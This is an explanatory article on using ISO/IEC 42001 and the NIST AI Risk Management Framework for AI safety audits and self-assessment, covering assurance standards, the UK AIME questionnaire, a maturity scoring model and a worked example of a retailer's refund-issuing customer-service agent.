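# Using ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for AI safety audits and self-assessment

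## What the two documents contain and what an audit needs

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, and outside firms can certify organisations that meet its requirements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance that lists outcomes an organisation should reach when it designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, and NIST does not offer a certificate for it.

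Companies use both documents to prepare for audits, and auditors, customers and legislators use them as yardsticks. But neither contains a test of whether a particular AI system is safe, so an assessor who wants to determine that needs more than these documents.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The system itself need not contain any AI. A hospital that buys an AI diagnostic tool has the beginnings of a management system if it has decided who may approve the tool, recorded the risks it considered and set up a routine for dealing with failures.

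Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) contain the standard's requirements. Clause 4 requires an organisation to identify which AI systems it develops, provides or uses, its role in relation to them, who has a stake in them, and the boundaries of its management system. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including for risk work, and clause 7 covers resources, competence, communication and documents. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out the planned risk work. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct the problems it finds.

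Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. Clauses 4 to 6 correspond roughly to planning, 7 and 8 to doing, 9 to checking and 10 to acting on the results. ISO's standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) follow the same cycle with the same clause numbers, so a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate already has much of the required management system in place.

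Clause 6 matters most for safety. It contains an AI risk assessment and an AI system impact assessment, which differ mainly in where they start. The risk assessment starts from the organisation's own AI objectives. The organisation identifies what could help or hinder them, estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, and determines the level of risk. The impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect. The organisation examines how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect them in the technical and social setting where the system will run. For example, a bank with a credit-scoring model might rank a discrimination lawsuit high in its risk assessment, while its impact assessment would describe what happens to an applicant the model wrongly turns down. The bank must take the impact assessment into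 account when it assesses risk.

The organisation compares each level of risk with its risk criteria, which separate acceptable from unacceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires such criteria, but the organisation chooses them. Designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. An auditor can record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, if the organisation has no criteria or ignores them. The auditor has much weaker grounds for doing so if the criteria merely seem lax, unless they conflict with a law or another obligation the organisation must meet.

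Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, measures that an organisation puts in place to treat a risk, in nine groups.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | Matters covered |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; a channel for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing power and staff |
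| A.5 Impacts | 4 | How to assess effects on people and society, and document them |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Development from objectives and design through testing and release to monitoring and event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | User documentation, outside reports, notice of incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible use, and use as intended |
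| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

Testing the AI system itself falls mainly under one of the 38 controls, A.6.2.4 on verification and validation. Monitoring the system after release falls mainly under another, A.6.2.6. Most of the others concern what the organisation decides, records and communicates.

No organisation has to apply every control in Annex A. It assesses its risks, chooses how to treat them, works out which controls the treatment needs, and then compares its selection with Annex A to check that it has overlooked nothing. It may also add controls of its own. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies those it leaves out. It may leave out a control because its own risk assessment showed no need for it. Two companies certified to the same standard can therefore run different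 controls, and anyone who wants to know which controls a certified company applies needs its Statement of Applicability as well as its certificate. Even the listed controls may not work, since according to a note to ISO/IEC's definition of "control", controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect.

The data protection officer Henry Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, called ISO/IEC 42001 light on detail and observed that an organisation may decide for itself what to monitor and measure. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one, and a new company may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational if it can show that suitable procedures and policies are in place. The standard is this flexible because the same text has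 to serve both a sole trader and a multinational. As a result, outsiders can learn from a certificate that a management system exists and conforms to the standard, but little about how strict that system is.

### The AI RMF

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to write the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) presents it as a voluntary resource for organisations of every size and sector. Version 1.0 is the relevant edition for the cases that follow, although NIST (2026) has released a draft successor.

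Its central part, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reproduces, divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and habits that everything else depends on. An organisation uses Map to establish what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect. It then uses Measure to test and track the risks it has mapped, and Manage to decide what to do about them, including whether to deploy the system. The functions are divided into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories, each of which briefly states an outcome. Govern has 19 subcategories, Map has 18, Measure has 22 and Manage has 13.

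How much an assessor can learn from a subcategory depends on its wording. Under MEASURE 2.11, on fairness, the organisation evaluates bias and documents the results. A company that finds severe bias and documents it has achieved that outcome, even if it should then act under Manage. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, is more demanding. It calls for regular evaluation of safety risks and a demonstration that the system to be deployed is safe and can fail safely. It also calls for the remaining risk to be within the organisation's risk tolerance, which is its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives.

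How much MEASURE 2.6 requires of a system depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation determines for itself under MAP 1.5. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. The assessor therefore has no set threshold for passing a system and no agreed method for measuring its risk. The one limit NIST sets is that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks. Somebody still has to judge whether a system has reached that limit, and the framework contains no procedure for settling disputes about it.

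The Core of the NIST framework states that "Actions do not constitute a checklist," and organisations may choose among its categories and subcategories. The companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. For MANAGE 1.1, which covers the decision whether to go ahead with a system, NIST's suggestions include using the test results from the organisation's Map and Measure work and tracking risks and benefits. These suggestions are sensible, but an organisation may adopt as many or as few as it likes, and NIST describes the Playbook too as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". Anyone who scores a company against the 72 subcategories therefore has to devise their own scoring method.

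Organisations can use profiles to adapt the AI RMF's general outcomes to a particular case. A current profile describes the outcomes an organisation reaches today, and a target profile describes those it wants. NIST expects a comparison of the two to reveal gaps, which an action plan can then close. A target profile is the closest thing in the framework to audit criteria, because the organisation commits itself in advance to outcomes an assessor could check, although it chooses those outcomes itself.

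Other profiles apply across many organisations. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote the Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024 for systems that produce text, images and similar content. It identifies twelve areas of risk and proposes more than two hundred actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

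### Matching one document to the other

Many organisations use both documents, and practitioners have drawn up crosswalks, which are tables that set passages of one beside passages of the other. NIST hosts a crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001, and its *Crosswalk Documents* names Microsoft as the provider. For each AI RMF subcategory, the table lists matching clauses of the standard or matching sections of Annex B, which gives guidance on the Annex A controls under corresponding numbers. Three of the rows are condensed below.

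| AI RMF | Matched passages in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.6: evaluate safety risks and demonstrate that the system is safe | Verification and validation (B.6.2.4), monitoring in operation (B.6.2.6), event logs (B.6.2.8), carrying out risk assessments (clause 8.2) |
| MAP 1.5: determine and document risk tolerances | General requirements on risk, including risk criteria (clause 6.1.1) |
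| GOVERN 2.2: train staff and partners in AI risk management | Competence (clause 7.2) |

MAP 1.5 closely matches clause 6.1.1, since a company that has written down its risk criteria under that clause has very nearly documented its risk tolerances. GOVERN 2.2 matches the standard only partly. It covers training and extends to partners outside the organisation, while the standard covers competence, defined as the ability to apply knowledge and skills, which a person can have without training or lack after it.

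MEASURE 2.6 is easy to misread, because a company can do everything in the right-hand column without achieving the outcome on the left. It could test its system, monitor it, keep logs and repeat its risk assessment on schedule, and the results could show that the system is dangerous. Another company could hold a certificate without doing everything on the right, for instance if it had justified leaving out event logs in its Statement of Applicability.

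NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that it endorses the other document or has found that either document fully covers the other. The crosswalk table also refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the published text, and some of its labels are wrong. For example, section B.2.2 appears as "AI policy" in one row and as "Customers" in another.

Dhiman objects more generally that such tables obscure differences that no mapping can remove. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management system, while the AI RMF addresses risk management over the life of an AI system. The objection seems right, but the crosswalk is still modestly useful. With it, an assessor who wants evidence on MEASURE 2.6 knows to start with the test reports that the company filed under A.6.2.4, but still has to read them.

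### The parts of an audit

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets the audit criteria, the requirements against which the auditor compares it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out the parts in more detail. It covers assurance on matters other than historical financial information, such as a company's sustainability programmes. Nothing in it is specific to AI, but it usefully lists what must be in place before anyone should rely on a conclusion.

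ISAE 3000 requires a subject that the auditor can identify and evaluate consistently, criteria that the people relying on the conclusion can see, enough evidence of sufficient quality, and a written report that sets out the conclusion. It also presupposes at least three parties: one responsible for the subject, an auditor who concludes on it, and the intended users of the conclusion. The auditor must be independent in mind and in appearance. The ethics code behind the standard lists threats to that independence, including the size of the fees, a financial interest in the client, long acquaintance, and other services sold to the same client. If the client restricts the work so tightly that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the auditor must ordinarily decline to take it on as an assurance engagement.

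The report must also convey a level of assurance, which is how much confidence the conclusion is meant to give its reader. ISAE 3000 defines two levels, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that a company followed its stated testing procedure. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of error and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. Reasonable assurance also requires the practitioner to examine the relevant internal controls by means other than asking the staff who run them, and to test that the controls operate effectively before relying on them.

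Under the IAASB's rules, a subject that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, and a practitioner who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance, the lower level, for that reason. This matters in AI safety, where an assessor who lacks evidence might be tempted to offer a weaker conclusion. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors report conformity and nonconformity instead, so a certificate is not equivalent to either level of assurance.

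The names for different kinds of assessment mostly reflect how independent the assessor is. In a self-assessment, an organisation judges its own practice and no outside party gives a conclusion on the result. This is quick, and the assessors know the system and can see everything. An internal audit, which clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires, adds defined criteria, evidence and some distance from the work under review. It remains internal even if a hired consultant carries it out, because ISO/IEC's definition counts an outside party acting on the organisation's behalf as internal.

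In a customer audit, or second-party audit, a buyer examines a supplier. The buyer has good reason to look closely at what affects its own purchase, but little reason to look at anything else. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the organisation nor its customer, but a body such as a certification firm that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies conduct them differently and rarely publish the results. External audits are less subjective, but those done after a system's release may find a problem only once it has done harm. The AI RMF does not require external auditors. MEASURE 1.3 calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a company can meet it with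 its own staff.

### When criteria are good enough

Even an independent auditor with full access can fail without usable criteria. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to have five characteristics. Relevant criteria produce information that helps users make decisions. Complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Reliable criteria allow different practitioners to evaluate the subject reasonably consistently in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria produce information free from bias, and understandable criteria produce information that its users can follow. Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations do not count as suitable criteria.

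Auditors can check parts of ISO/IEC 42001 reliably. The organisation must have its scope available in documented form, and any two auditors will agree on whether it does. They will probably also agree on whether it has risk criteria. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process whose repeated use can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". Auditors may well disagree on whether a process meets this requirement, because validity is a matter of judgement and the clause contains no method for establishing it.

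MEASURE 2.6 is a weaker audit criterion because it has no agreed test or fixed threshold, so one assessor might accept a demonstration of safety that another rejects. It may also not be neutral, since an organisation that sets its own tolerance could do so after seeing the test results. Relevance depends on who uses the audit. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier is well run, but much less useful to a regulator deciding whether a particular model may go on sale.

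One argument for treating the two documents as suitable criteria is that IAASB presumes criteria to be suitable if a recognised body of experts issued them after a transparent process, and ISO, IEC and NIST can fairly claim to fit that description. However, the presumption holds only if the criteria are relevant to what the users need to know and there are no indications to the contrary. NIST's statement that its actions are not a checklist looks like such an indication. The IAASB standard also allows a practitioner to report on a single aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the practitioner may need to make clear that the conclusion covers nothing else. For example, an auditor could give assurance that a company had documented its risk tolerance without giving a conclusion on whether its system was safe.

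Criteria are "audit-grade" here if they are specific and complete enough that competent auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Requiring the same conclusion is a stricter form of the reliability test in ISAE 3000, which requires only reasonable consistency. The auditors must be competent because agreement among unqualified ones proves nothing. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, likewise describes reliability in terms of "similarly qualified practitioners". The criteria must be complete because they could otherwise produce agreement by omitting whatever is hard to judge.

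To bring MEASURE 2.6 up to this grade for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, someone would have to specify, before testing began, the chatbot's version, the hazard (say, advice to take a dangerous dose), a fixed set of test questions, a rule for marking the answers, the highest tolerable number of failures, and the time within which staff must be able to switch the chatbot off. Auditors could then agree on whether the chatbot passed. They could agree even if the threshold were far too generous, so the threshold itself would need to be justified. General frameworks leave most of these details open.

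### Processes, systems and claims about risk

The chatbot example also shows why two competent audits of the same company may answer different questions. An auditor can judge the company's processes by checking whether it assessed the risks when it planned to, whether the right manager accepted the remaining risks, and whether staff handled the last incident as the procedure requires. The evidence is mostly records and interviews, the finding can cover many products, and ISO/IEC 42001 supplies criteria. According to the AIQI Consortium's answers about the standard, it focuses on organisational practices rather than individual AI systems.

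An assessor can instead judge the system by finding out how often this version of the chatbot gives dangerous advice, and under what conditions. This requires testing the chatbot itself, and the results can go out of date when a new version is released. MEASURE 2.6 suggests this kind of judgement but does not specify a test or a threshold.

A reviewer can instead judge a claim about risk. If the company states that fewer than one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, for example, the reviewer asks whether its evidence and reasoning support that statement. Accountants call this an attestation engagement, in which someone other than the practitioner measures the subject and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. A claim can be much more specific than a general framework, and so easier to test. But the company chose the claim,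 and may have chosen one it could defend. IAASB advises practitioners who report on one part of a larger subject to consider whether the company has more significant programmes with worse results that it is not reporting. The same suspicion is warranted when a developer makes a precise claim about one hazard and none about the others.

A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. A chatbot can be harmless even if the company that released it was careless, or dangerous despite the company's care because nobody has yet thought of the right test. A claim that the chatbot rarely causes harm may be true only because few people use it for anything serious. The claim then stops being true when a hospital adopts the chatbot, even though neither the chatbot nor the company's procedures have changed.

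## Self-assessment before an audit: a UK government tool and a scored NIST questionnaire

A company can assess its own practice before paying for an outside audit, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI RMF includes a way to score the result. In 2024 two groups tried to make self-assessment easier. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted a set of multiple-choice questions, mainly for small companies. A group of researchers turned the AI RMF's subcategories into statements that a company scores from 1 to 5. Both questionnaires cover an organisation's processes and include no tests of AI systems.

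### AI Management Essentials

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), or AIME, is a draft questionnaire for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI in its ordinary business. DSIT wrote it mainly for small companies and start-ups, because many firms had told the department they found the growing number of AI frameworks hard to navigate. A larger company could use AIME for a single division or subsidiary.

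To write the questions, DSIT reviewed existing frameworks, picked out ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act, and looked for themes common to all three. It then tried a prototype in three pilots with companies and discussed it in three workshops with regulators, government departments and small firms. The public consultation opened on 6 November 2024.

The draft has ten sections. Three cover internal processes: the record of AI systems, the AI policy and fairness. Five cover risk: impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation and data protection. The last two cover communication: how people can report problems and what the organisation tells outsiders about its systems.

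Each section opens with a statement of good practice, followed by questions about its parts. In the first section, a company ticks a box to say whether it keeps a record of its AI systems. If it doesn't, it skips to the next section. If it does, it also ticks whether the record includes all, most or some of its systems, whether it has a process for adding new ones, whether it gets documentation from its suppliers, and how often it reviews the record.

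Some questions come almost directly from ISO/IEC 42001. In question 5.2.1, a company says whether its risk assessments are designed to give the consistent, valid and comparable results that clause 6.1.2 requires. Even auditors may disagree about that, so a manager's "yes" is weak evidence. The question could still be useful if it prompts the manager to check whether two colleagues would rate the same risk the same way.

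The question most directly about safety, 5.5, is whether the company has defined risk thresholds or critical conditions under which it would have to stop developing or using its AI systems. A company sees this question only if it has just said that it has processes for responding to failures in at least some of its systems. A company with no such processes skips to 5.6, so the least prepared companies would never see 5.5. The draft also has no question on whether anybody could switch a system off.

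DSIT suggested that people with wide knowledge of the organisation should fill in the form, for example a chief technology officer with help from an AI ethics officer or a human resources manager. They only tick boxes and need not cite evidence. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions, but the consultation draft contained neither. DSIT said that completing AIME would not amount to certification or to compliance with the three frameworks it is based on.

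The consultation closed on 29 January 2025 with 65 responses. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), which contains the government's reply, reports that the vast majority of respondents thought AIME valuable. The accountancy body ICAEW agreed in its *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025) that small companies struggle to keep up with the rules and frameworks, and wrote that such a tool "could be vital". Responsible AI UK, a national research network, supported AIME as a starting point but wanted more precision and clearer terms.

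Most of the criticism was that the questions did not suit everyone who had to answer them. Respondents found some questions too technical or too subjective for people without AI expertise. Companies that rent a model from a supplier often cannot see what data it was trained on, so they could not answer the questions about data and bias. A few respondents doubted the value of recording how often a company reviews its AI policy, since the quality of the review matters more. Many wanted separate routes through the questions for companies of different sizes and roles.

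DSIT had also suggested making AIME part of government procurement, so that companies selling AI to the government would have to complete it and demonstrate a baseline of good practice. An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed this would be a strong incentive. Most also thought it could harm competition, because small firms have fewer people to fill in such forms. Respondents also pointed out that the government would need some kind of audit to check the answers.

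In the reply, last updated on 6 February 2026, DSIT said it "will not be publishing AIME" and so would not require it in procurement. It accepted that the tool's scope had been too broad and now plans narrower guidance for small and medium-sized companies that deploy AI. DSIT's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a separate product with a spreadsheet workbook, is for people who design, buy or deliver AI products. A company can still work through the AIME draft as a list of questions, but it won't receive a rating or recommended actions.

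### A maturity model for the AI RMF

A maturity model describes the stages through which an organisation's abilities typically develop, so that the organisation can see where it stands and what to improve next. Companies have used such models in technology management since the 1980s. NIST has published similar tiers for cybersecurity and privacy, but the AI RMF has none. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) built a maturity model based on the AI RMF in *Evolving AI Risk Management*.

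They wanted to narrow the gap between what companies promise and what they do. They cite an earlier study by Dotan and others, which found that 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, specialist staff or thought leadership in 2022. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log.

The questionnaire covers nine topics and has 60 statements by the researchers' count, though their appendix lists 59. Each statement describes something the company does, such as regularly evaluating and documenting bias and fairness issues, and most are marked with the numbers of the AI RMF subcategories they come from. Dotan and colleagues avoided statements like "Our AI systems are fair" because an evaluator can check whether a company carried out an evaluation much more easily than whether a system is fair.

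A company does not have to score everything. Some statements apply from the planning stage, others once the company is collecting data and building a model, and others only after deployment. The company can score every statement or just the nine topics, for each AI system or for the whole organisation.

Dotan and colleagues write that the statements jointly cover every subcategory of the AI RMF. However, none of them is labelled with MEASURE 2.6, the safety subcategory. The closest is statement 8a, under which the company shows that a system is valid, reliable and meets the company's own standards. If those standards don't mention safety, a company could get the top score on every statement without showing that its system is safe.

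To score a statement, the evaluator rates the company low, medium or high on three things:

- **Coverage** is how much of the relevant AI RMF material the company's activities address. A company that evaluates security but not fairness has lower coverage on the topic of measuring risk than one that evaluates both.
- **Robustness** is how well organised the activities are. The evaluator considers whether they are regular, follow company-wide policies, have trained staff and enough resources, adapt to changes, and involve senior management and all the core business units. Dotan and colleagues derived these ideals from NIST's tiers for cybersecurity and privacy.
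- **Input diversity** is how wide a range of people inside and outside the company contribute to the activities.

A low rating counts as one point, a medium rating as two and a high rating as three. The total determines the score.

| Score | Points | Ratings that produce it, in any order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | High, high, high |
| 4 | 8 | High, high, medium |
| 3 | 6 or 7 | High, high, low; high, medium, medium; high, medium, low; medium, medium, medium |
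| 2 | 4 or 5 | High, low, low; medium, medium, low; medium, low, low |
| 1 | 3 | Low, low, low |

The three ratings have equal weight, so a tested emergency stop can score the same as an untested one, even though the tested one would be far more useful in an emergency. Suppose one company has an emergency stop for all its AI systems, with trained staff, a company-wide procedure and monthly tests, but consulted hardly anyone about it. It rates high on coverage, high on robustness and low on input diversity, so it scores 3. Another company consulted customers, outside experts and every department about its emergency stop, but has never tested it or trained anyone to use it. It rates high on coverage, low on robustness and high on input diversity, so it also scores 3.

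The evaluator must also describe the evidence for each score, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see where the disagreement lies. This is the model's main advantage over AIME. The evidence can be a document, first-hand knowledge of how the company works, or a note that the evaluator found nothing. Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to distinguish having no evidence that the company does something from having evidence that it does not.

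The evaluator can average the scores by AI RMF function (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) or by theme, such as fairness, privacy or security. A company with a high average for Govern and low averages for the other functions may have written policies that it does not follow. Averages by theme can show that a company with a good record on privacy has neglected fairness.

The model has had little testing. Dotan and colleagues tried it in consultations and dry runs with start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, including members of the NIST team behind the AI RMF. These participants were a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to be available, and the paper contains no scores from them.

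It does contain two worked scores for the topic of measuring risk, each based on a single public document. Duolingo, a language-learning company, had published an 18-page set of AI standards for its English test. Dotan and colleagues rated the standards high on coverage, medium on robustness and low on input diversity, because they did not provide for direct contact with test takers or universities. Those ratings add up to six points, which gives a score of 3. OpenAI's April 2023 statement of its approach to safety, which runs to 1,200 words, rated low on all three and scored 1. It addressed only two of the risk areas that NIST lists, performance and privacy.

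These scores reflect what the two companies chose to publish in those documents. In December 2023 OpenAI published a 27-page framework on catastrophic risk, which Dotan and colleagues thought suggested plans for high robustness in that one area. An evaluator inside OpenAI would have had much more information than either document contains, and might have given a quite different score.

Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) presented the model again in July 2024 in *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance*, which appeared in a publication of IEEE-USA, a US engineers' organisation. In their earlier paper, they had described plans to record how groups of evaluators use the model and to score a wide range of companies. The model's statements use the subcategory numbers from AI RMF 1.0, which NIST is revising, so someone will have to match them to the new version.

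### A worked example

Larkfield is a fictional company that sells furniture online and has 90 employees. Its customer-service agent is an AI system that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to £200 without a person's approval. The agent runs on a language model that Larkfield rents from a supplier.

Larkfield is considering applying for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its operations manager starts by scoring four AI RMF subcategories on Dotan's scale. Here, "coverage" means how much of a subcategory Larkfield's practice addresses. The last row of the table lists the matching ISO/IEC 42001 clauses and Annex A controls from the crosswalk that NIST hosts.

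| | GOVERN 1.6: inventory of AI systems | MAP 5.1: likelihood and size of impacts | MEASURE 2.5: validity and reliability | MANAGE 2.4: ability to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes; the inventory lists seven systems | Yes; staff have estimated nine impacts | Yes; the agent got 960 of 1,000 test questions right | No; staff assume that the supplier could stop the agent |
| Document that would prove it | Dated inventory with a contact for each system | Register with the likelihood, size and basis of each impact | Test report for the current version, with known limits | Shutdown procedure and record of a drill (neither exists) |
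| Coverage, robustness, input diversity | High, high, high | High, medium, high | High, high, medium | Low, low, low |
| Score | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gap | None found | No date for repeating the estimates | Only staff wrote the test questions | No switch, no procedure, nobody with authority to act |
| Owner | IT manager | Head of customer service | Lead engineer | Nobody yet; the chief executive must appoint someone |
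| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.4.2 to A.4.6 | Clause 6.1.2; A.5.2 | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5, A.6.2.7, A.8.2 | A.6.1.3, A.6.2.7, A.8.2, A.9.4 |

**Inventory.** In its Playbook, NIST describes an inventory as an organised database that can hold system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of the people responsible. Staff can use a good inventory to quickly find out when a model was last updated or how many users it affects. NIST prefers an inventory of every system because a partial one may be less useful.

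The match with ISO/IEC 42001 is loose here. Controls A.4.2 to A.4.6 concern the data, tools, computing power and people behind AI systems. Larkfield could document all of this for the seven systems it knows about and still have overlooked an eighth. Clause 4, which requires it to identify its AI systems, is at least as relevant.

**Impacts.** MAP 5.1 calls for an estimate of the likelihood and size of each identified impact, good or bad. The estimates can draw on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. One of Larkfield's nine entries is refunds to people who are not entitled to them. Larkfield expects this in one conversation in 2,000, at an average of £80. With 10,000 conversations a month, that is five wrong refunds and a £400 loss, which the company can easily bear.

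But the estimate assumes that errors stay rare. If a fraudster finds wording that reliably gets a £200 refund and uses it 1,000 times over a weekend, the loss is £200,000 unless somebody stops the agent. The reassuring entry under MAP 5.1 therefore depends on being able to stop the agent, which Larkfield cannot do according to its entry under MANAGE 2.4, and the scoring does not connect the two.

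**Validity and reliability.** Larkfield's test report is decent evidence that the agent answers ordinary questions correctly. MEASURE 2.5 also covers the limits of such results, and Larkfield has recorded that the agent does badly when a customer asks about two orders at once. But the score of 4 doesn't reflect how well the agent handles refunds, because all 1,000 questions were requests for information. An evaluator who noticed this might well have rated coverage medium instead of high, which would have lowered the score to 3.

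To meet MANAGE 2.4, a company needs a working way to bypass, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing this. NIST says this may be necessary when, for example, risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, the organisation cannot reduce them adequately, or it detects an impending risk. Larkfield has neither. Its supplier could presumably cut off the model, but nobody at Larkfield has found out how to request this or how long it would take.

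NIST's crosswalk is of little help here. It matches MANAGE 2.4 with controls on responsible development processes, technical documentation, information for users and intended use. None of their titles mentions switching anything off, and Larkfield could produce a document for each control without describing a way to stop the agent. For the related subcategory on retiring systems safely, the crosswalk lists A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, and Larkfield could usefully check that control too.

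Larkfield also needs a plan for what happens after it shuts the system down. NIST warns that ending a system indiscriminately can increase risk, and a shop that loses its only customer-service channel on a Saturday would leave customers without help. A sensible procedure would pass waiting customers to staff, or at least tell them when someone will reply.

### What the average hides

Larkfield's average is (5 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3.5, which is above the middle of the scale. Another company could score 4, 3, 3 and 4 on the same four subcategories and also average 3.5. That company has a mediocre record of its impacts and tests but can probably stop its agent. For a system that pays out money unsupervised, the second company's position is clearly better, even though the averages are the same.

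The lowest score on Dotan's scale is 1, so a company with no shutdown mechanism gets the same score as one with a weak mechanism. Starting the scale at zero would make a missing mechanism easier to see in the table, but it would barely change the average. Larkfield would still average 3.25 with a zero for MANAGE 2.4.

Averaging by function does not solve this either. In this small example, Manage contains only one item, so its average is 1 and the problem is obvious. But in the full questionnaire, 24 statements carry a Manage number, and only two (7k and 9i) concern switching a system off or taking it offline. If Larkfield scored 4 on the other 22 and 1 on these two, its Manage average would be (22 × 4 + 2 × 1) ÷ 24 = 3.75. A company that scored only the nine topics would lose even more detail, since statement 7k is one of 14 under risk mitigation.

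Larkfield can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which items it will not trade off against others. For example, it could rule that no agent may issue refunds until MANAGE 2.4 scores at least 4 and staff have successfully stopped the agent in a drill. It can still report the average, but it should show the lowest score beside it. Choosing these items requires judgement about the system. Being able to switch the system off matters much more for an agent that can spend money than for a tool that suggests headlines to an editor.

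### What an outside auditor can use

If Larkfield later seeks a certificate, its self-assessment will save the auditor some time. The auditor can choose a sample of systems from the inventory. The company's decisions about which systems and departments to assess are a first draft of the scope of its management system. The row of documents lets the auditor ask for evidence, such as the test report, by name, and the row of owners shows whom to interview.

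The auditor should check the self-assessment before relying on it. Suppose the auditor compares the inventory with Larkfield's card payments and finds that the marketing team pays for an AI writing assistant that nobody listed. The inventory is still useful once someone adds this eighth system, but its score of 5 and the entry "none found" under gaps were wrong. The auditor would also want to review any items Larkfield marked as not applicable, because excluded items cannot lower the average.

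The scores themselves are almost useless to the auditor, who has to reach an independent conclusion from the evidence. No point on Dotan's scale corresponds to conformity or nonconformity with a requirement. Larkfield could score 4 for testing and still receive a nonconformity because its engineers had departed from their own test plan. If its risk assessment and treatment plan had never identified the need for a shutdown procedure, it could also score 1 for switching off without receiving a nonconformity.

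An auditor has more reason to trust low scores than high ones. Larkfield had little to gain by inventing a weakness, unless the operations manager wanted a bigger budget, so the 1 is a good reason to look closely at how the company handles failures. The 5 might be accurate or too generous, and the auditor cannot tell which without repeating the assessment.

Nor does the exercise replace the internal audit and management review that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, although its results can inform both.

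### How far to trust self-given scores

Companies are likely to rate themselves too kindly, because the people who know a system best have often spent months building it. NIST mentions groupthink, confirmation bias and the sunk cost fallacy (the tendency to persist with something because one has already invested in it) in the Playbook. It suggests that staff who test a system should be independent of its developers and report to risk managers or directly to executives. NIST also notes in the AI RMF that independent review can reduce internal biases and potential conflicts of interest.

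Dotan and colleagues expect their model's current guidelines to lead to "vast variations in evaluator behaviors", because evaluators will differ over what counts as evidence and how much of it merits a high rating. They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Because the model covers processes and not results, a company could rate as mature on their scale while its systems did a lot of harm.

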